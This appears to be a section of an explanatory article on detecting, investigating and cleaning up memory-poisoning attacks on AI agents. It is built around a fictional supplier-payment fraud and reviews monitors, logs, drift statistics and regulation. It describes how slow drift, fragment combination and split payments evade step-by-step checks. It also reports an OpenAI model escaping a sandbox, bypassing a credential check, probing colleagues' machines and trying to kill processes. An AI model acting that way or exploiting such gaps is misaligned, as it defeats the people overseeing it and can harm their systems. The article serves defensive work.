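Two different histories could have led to that session. In one, a clerk really did phone Northfield in March, and the agent recorded the call. In the other, the agent copied the claim from the fraudster's form. If both histories produced the same note, the checker reads the same text x either way, and any decision c that depends only on that text must also be the same:

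x(genuine) = x(fraud), so c(x(genuine)) = c(x(fraud)).

The checker therefore has to approve both payments or block both. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the difference between the two cases is in a document from six weeks earlier. The checker needs the March record, or a label on the note that shows where the claim came from.

A checker in March would have seen only ordinary filing and note-taking.

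Harm can also build up in steps that are each too small to notice. Suppose the checker flags any payment that goes out more than five days sooner than the last one to the same supplier. Northfield, a supplier with thirty-day terms, asks each month to be paid two days sooner, and the agent agrees and records the new terms. After ten months, the agent is paying Northfield in ten days, and the checker has flagged none of the payments.

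Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied how such attacks develop, using 2,614 simulated trajectories of agents with memory. They tested four kinds of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. They tracked whether the attack succeeded and what happened to the agent over time. The colleague describes the work in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation.

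Evaluations that covered only individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack developed. A company that closes an alert because the agent has gone back to normal could therefore close it too early.

The article doesn't give detection rates, the names of the models or the researchers' method for scoring each step. Their result is good evidence that these attacks can get past step-by-step checks in simulation, but a company can't use it to estimate what share of attacks its own checks would miss.

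Checking each memory separately has a similar weakness. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites an attack that combines fragments that are harmless individually but harmful together. In accounts payable, one note might record that Northfield is changing banks, and another that the company treats messages from a certain address as confirmed. A reviewer who saw only one of these notes could reasonably accept it.

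### A monitor that reads the whole run

OpenAI built a monitor for whole trajectories after its long-running model escaped a sandbox and worked around a credential check. According to OpenAI, the monitor checks the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

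A monitor that reads the whole session can catch failures in which each step looks acceptable on its own. If a payments agent splits a large invoice into two payments, each below the approval limit, a check on single payments will pass both. The monitor can detect that both settle the same invoice.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations from its own internal use in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low in severity. It did not publish the number of replays or the share of bad actions caught.

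Even a perfect result on a small set would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a monitor caught all 20 serious actions in a test. A monitor that really misses 14% of them would still get a perfect score about one time in 20, since

0.86^20 ≈ 5%.

The replays were also inexact. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same bad action, because its behaviour is partly random and the researchers can't perfectly reconstruct the original environment. Because every case came from a situation where the model had already gone wrong, the test couldn't show how often the monitor interrupts harmless work, or whether it catches kinds of failure that OpenAI hasn't seen.

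OpenAI's judgement of severity is debatable too. In one of the misses, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before running. Calling the second case minor makes sense if the rating depends on the damage done, but a company that wants to predict what the agent will try next might well rate it higher. An outside evaluator with access to the replays could have given a second opinion.

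OpenAI's model works for a long time on one problem, whereas the payments agent starts a new session every day, so a monitor that reads the whole April session still doesn't see the March form. Giving the monitor every session since March would soon overfill its context window, and summarising the older ones could drop the detail that matters, as compaction can for the agent itself. A more practical monitor would look up the earlier records relevant to today's payment, which requires the company to have kept and linked them.

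Public test data for such monitors covers much shorter periods. Pinjari (2026), in *AgentDrift*, presents 12,536 synthetic trajectories with a label on every step, so that a developer can test whether a monitor finds the point where hostile text entered and the steps it corrupted. The set includes 5,536 attacks that worked, 1,500 that failed, 4,000 ordinary runs and 1,500 "hard negatives", a usual term for harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The average trajectory has

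71,024 / 12,536 ≈ 5.7 steps,

which the payments agent may exceed on one invoice. A good score on this benchmark would say little about finding a cause from six weeks earlier.

Pinjari also used a language model to screen the generated trajectories and found, after auditing 1,200 by hand, that the model had misjudged the hard negatives. The model was checking a dataset rather than monitoring a live agent, but a company that uses a language model as its monitor should expect some of the same mistakes.

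### What the company has to record

An investigator who starts with a wrong payment has to work back to its cause. The table lists the records this takes.

| Record | What it should contain | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source content | The document or message, its sender and its time of arrival | What the agent read |
| Memory writes and edits | The old and new text, the reason for the change and the source | How a claim got into memory |
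| Retrievals | Every stored item that entered the context window | Which memories were present at the time |
| Actions | Each tool call with its inputs and result | What the agent did |
| Credentials used | The key or account behind each action | Whether the agent acted, or someone with a stolen key |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, and what the screen showed them | What the approver could have noticed |
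| Versions | The model, system prompt, skills and memory settings | Whether a change in the software changed the behaviour |

Suppose the agent received the March form on 17 March and the invoice on 28 April. A log of the Northfield fraud might then contain these entries, each listed with the earlier entries it depends on.

| Entry | Date | Event | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 17 March | Supplier form arrives from Northfield's mailbox | |
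| W1 | 17 March | Agent stores a note that the company has verified the new account | D1 |
| D2 | 28 April | Invoice arrives with the new account number | |
| R1 | 28 April | Memory search returns the note | W1 |
| A1 | 28 April | Agent prepares the payment with its own ledger key | D2, R1 |
| P1 | 28 April | Clerk approves the payment, which the screen describes as going to a verified account | A1 |
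| T1 | 29 April | Bank transfers the money | P1 |
| U1 | 29 April | Agent changes the account in the supplier record | R1, T1 |

When Northfield complains in June, the investigator can follow the last column from T1 back through P1, A1, R1 and W1 to D1. Ordinary accounting software would probably have kept the invoice, the approval and the transfer anyway. W1 and R1 connect the form to the payment. W1 records which document the note came from, without which the investigator could trace the payment only as far as a note that looks like the company's own. R1 records that the note was part of the April session. If R1 were missing, the investigator would have a suspicious note and a wrong payment but couldn't show that the agent had seen the note.

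The log also has no entry for a phone call. That is useful evidence only if every real call leaves one.

A company that logs only tool calls can easily miss an agent's memory retrievals. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies the detection of memory poisoning from such logs, using 2,520 runs of a delayed attack on nine open models. This kind of detector depends on memory retrieval appearing in the log as a call. An agent that searches its memory with a tool creates such an entry, but HERMES needs no search because it copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. For such an agent, the harness would have to record the loaded text.

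The detector in that paper also took its evidence only from the session in which the attack went off, because the three earlier sessions should contain no sign of data theft. This evidence might help a company notice a leak, but wouldn't by itself identify the document that started it. The paper's subtitle describes its standalone detector as "falsified", so a company shouldn't rely on this kind of detection alone.

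Microsoft says that Copilot, a released product, records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, where security staff can search for a field called MemoryUpdated, combine it with their other data and build alerts on it. In the Northfield log, that record would correspond to part of W1. Microsoft says it aims to trace the rest of the chain, from the content Copilot processed, to what it stored, to how that influenced later interactions. Microsoft doesn't mention retrievals in its description of the logged event, so a company can't assume that the audit log would contain R1 or its link to the payment.

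### Which memory caused the action

R1 shows that the note was in the context window, but the agent might have prepared the payment anyway. To find out, the investigator can run the session again with and without the note, and compare how often the agent prepares the payment. For note i, the effect is

P(payment | all retrieved notes) − P(payment | all retrieved notes except i).

If the agent prepares the payment in nine of ten runs with the note and one of ten without it, the note's estimated effect is 0.8. *DriftGuard* aims to measure each memory's causal effect in this sense while the agent is in service, so that it can detect harmful influence whether or not the memory looks suspicious.

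The number of runs rises with the number of retrieved notes. With 15 notes and ten runs for each comparison, the investigator needs 16 × 10 = 160 runs to explain one payment. That is reasonable after a large loss, but too slow and expensive for every invoice.

Removing one note at a time can also give the wrong answer. If the expenses agent has copied the false claim into another note, the same search may return both. When the investigator removes only one, the agent still pays because of the other, so each note appears to have no effect. The investigator has to remove related notes together, and can use the log to find them.

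### Noticing a change in behaviour

To detect drift before a supplier complains, a company can record how the agent behaves in normal weeks and use that as a baseline. Useful measures for the payments agent include the number of exceptions it grants, invoices it pays early, and notes it writes from suppliers' documents.

Alarms on single weeks miss small, lasting changes. Factories have long used a cumulative sum for this problem, which adds up small excesses until they become large. If xₜ is the number of exceptions in week t and μ is the normal average, the running total is

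Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k),

where k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The company investigates when S goes above a limit h. Suppose the agent normally grants four exceptions a week, k is 1 and h is 8. If the agent starts granting seven a week, S rises by two each week and passes the limit in the fifth. An alarm set at ten exceptions in any one week would never go off. A lower h would catch the change sooner but raise more false alarms.

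It matters a lot which weeks the company treats as normal. A baseline that updates itself will follow slow drift. If exceptions grow by δ a week and the baseline is the average of the last m weeks, the gap between them stays at

δ(m + 1) / 2.

If the number of exceptions grows by half an exception a week, each week's count is 1.25 above the average of the previous four weeks, however many exceptions the agent eventually grants. The company therefore needs a fixed reference period that an employee has reviewed and approved. The agent's first weeks are a poor choice if nobody has checked them, because hostile text can have a particularly strong effect when it enters an empty memory, as the Letta results showed.

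A new model or prompt will shift the measures for harmless reasons, and the company can use its version records to help explain those shifts. Before switching, it could run the same month of old invoices through both versions and check the cases where the results differ.

None of this would catch the Northfield fraud, in which one account number changes once, so the company also needs alerts on memory changes. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security vendor Forcepoint to store each memory with its source, whether a user has confirmed it, and a risk score. Wording meant to shape future behaviour would raise the score, as would a contact or vendor new to the system. The proposal would also hold back new memories that contradict old ones, with extra weight on payment and bank details.

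An alert of that kind could have gone out on 17 March, six weeks before any money moved, when the new account number conflicted with the one on file. Genuine changes would also trigger it. If the company has 2,000 suppliers and 3% of them change banks in a year, that makes 60 alerts, or a little more than one a week. Few would involve fraud, but checking them wouldn't be wasted work, because the company already requires a phone call for every changed account. An alert on any note that mentions a supplier would be far less useful, since the agent writes such notes all day.

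### Periodic review, and who gets the alarm

Even with alerts, someone should go through the memory from time to time. A random sample is a weak way to do this. If the store holds 3,000 notes and a reviewer reads 50, the chance of finding one particular false note is

50 / 3,000 ≈ 1.7%.

Source labels make the search much easier, because the reviewer could list only the notes that come from outside the company and mention bank accounts, approvals or exceptions, then read all of them. Skills are also worth reading in full, since the agent may repeat one bad step with every new supplier.

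The company can review the agent's authority at the same time. Under re-authorisation, a permission ends on a set date unless a named employee renews it. Every quarter, for example, the finance manager might check how the agent used its ledger key and remove any permission it didn't need. This offers no protection if the manager renews everything with one click, so the renewal screen should show the agent's payments and exceptions, and any changes to its model or instructions since the last renewal.

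OpenAI's monitor alerts the user, but the payments agent may be running at two in the morning, when no user is present. The alert has to reach someone on duty who can pause the agent and knows how to handle the invoices this delays. Sending it only to the clerk who approved the payment is risky, because the clerk may defend the decision or have gone home. The alert also shouldn't go through the agent's own mailbox, where a misled agent could file it away as routine. A second copy of the same model is a weak substitute for a person, as the CEO agent in Anthropic's shop showed.

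### Cleaning up after a false memory

If the investigator finds the March note in June, deleting it immediately would be a mistake because it would destroy evidence and leave any copies in place.

The company should first stop the agent and the timer that would restart it the next morning. It should then cancel the agent's credentials, because the fraudster may also have obtained a key. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets criteria for AI in the Australian government, warns that agents that aren't shut down properly can keep their access and continue to act. Before changing anything else, the company should save a copy of the agent's memory and logs.

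The next job is to find entries that came from the false one. Start with the March note as the only suspect. Add every entry that the agent wrote in a session where it had retrieved a suspect, and repeat until the list stops growing. In symbols, with B₀ as the original note,

Bⱼ₊₁ = Bⱼ ∪ {entries written in sessions that retrieved something in Bⱼ}.

If 20 sessions retrieved the note and each wrote five entries, the first round adds 100 suspect entries. Most of them will be harmless, such as a note on another supplier's delivery times. The method flags many harmless entries because the log records which entries were present together, but not which ones influenced each other. Without the retrieval records, the company would have to suspect everything the agent wrote after 17 March.

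*MemoryDojo* narrowed the search by comparing copies of the memory from before and after the session in which the hostile text was planted, which identified the original entries. It then sorted later sessions that retrieved hostile content by whether that content came from the original entries, entries the agent wrote afterwards, or both. An investigator has to work out what the hostile content was before searching for it, whereas the researchers already knew because they had planted it.

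The company could instead restore the copy of the memory from 16 March. This removes every entry derived from the note, but it also removes three months of legitimate entries, including new delivery addresses and perhaps an instruction to hold some payments. As a compromise, the company could restore the old copy, put back the later entries that never came into contact with a suspect entry, and check the others against the ledger or with the people concerned. The restored notes may also be out of date. The old copy is clean only if the sender's first message arrived in March, so the investigator should look for earlier ones.

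Cleaning the memory doesn't undo what the agent already did based on it. The company has to review every payment from a session that retrieved a suspect entry, try to recover the money, and tell Northfield. It also has to search the ledger for the false account number, because after U1 the agent could pay the fraudster using the supplier record alone, and a search based on retrievals would miss those payments. Other agents that read the same ledger or memory need the same check.

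Before restarting the agent, the company should close the route that let the form in. It can then send a copy of the March form and the April invoice through a test version of the agent that has no access to real money. A model may refuse correctly on one run and fail on the next, so the company should repeat the test several times and include a few differently worded forms.

### What monitoring costs

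Hostile documents are rare, so most alarms from a filter or monitor will be false, and each one takes time. If a clerk spends 15 minutes on each of two alarms a day, that comes to

2 × 15 × 250 / 60 = 125 hours a year,

which a finance department might accept for an agent that handles 50,000 documents. Reading the complete record of every document would be another matter. At 200 documents a day and three minutes each, it would take ten hours a day, more than one full-time job, and would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

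While an agent is paused, invoices go unpaid and suppliers may charge late fees. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards conservative and has since tuned them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. A company can limit the damage from false alarms by pausing just the affected payment or all payments to the affected supplier, and stopping the agent completely only when there are signs that its key or whole memory is at risk.

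The logs are also a security risk because, to show what the agent read, they may have to hold suppliers' bank details, employees' messages and any password that someone pasted into an email. A thief who got into the logs might learn more than from the agent's memory, because the logs also keep information that is no longer in memory. Deleting a person's data from memory therefore achieves little if the logs still hold a full copy.

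A company can limit the sensitive data in an agent's log. The log can refer to an email in the mail archive instead of copying it, and store a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, to show whether anyone has altered the original. Software can remove passwords and keys before writing each entry. The agent should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and few employees need to read the full text. The fingerprint can't restore a deleted email, so the company has to keep the archive for as long as investigators might need it.

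The log should cover the time a memory entry can stay in use plus the time the company might take to notice any harm it causes. If notes last 125 days and a complaint takes another 60, the company needs 185 days of logs, slightly over six months. It needs more if the agent rewrites notes and each new version starts a new 125-day period.

A model that monitors the logs also reads the hostile text in them, which could mislead the monitor just as it did the payments agent. Giving the monitor minimal permissions limits the damage. If it can only pause the agent and send alerts, an attacker who fools it can suppress an alert or trigger a false one, but can't use it to move money.

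### What official rules require

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the AI systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system in its work, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

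These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the amendment moved the start date of the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

Even then, the payments agent may fall outside them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas the stand-alone category covers. Paying suppliers' invoices doesn't obviously fit any of these, though screening job applicants or assessing people's credit could well fit. The Act's general duty to log events also doesn't list memory writes or retrievals, so a provider could arguably record every decision and still leave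 out the entries that connect the March form to the April payment. The six-month minimum would be slightly too short for the 185 days in the example.

Security agencies have addressed agents more directly, but their guidance is advisory. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It lists memory among the components that enlarge an agent's attack surface. The guidance advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, control their privileges strictly and monitor them continuously under human oversight.

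A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives examples of such monitoring: live monitoring, alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt or stop the agent. A log of actions and outcomes would include the Northfield payment but might not include the note that led to it. The Digital Transformation Agency also asks for monitoring of drift and changes in an agent's constraints and authorisations, and for a way to return to the last known safe state. A company can return to that state only if it has kept earlier copies of the agent's memory.

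In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also started a programme on agents in February 2026, which aims to develop technical standards and guidance, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes a request for information, with a deadline of 9 March, in which NIST asked how organisations should audit agents' activity, keep it traceable and respond to incidents. Such a request gathers opinions and imposes no duties.

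A company that followed the agencies' advice to start with low-risk tasks would probably not let its agent release payments at first. It could have the agent match invoices and draft payments for a few months while an employee makes each transfer, and use that time to test the alerts and build the baseline.
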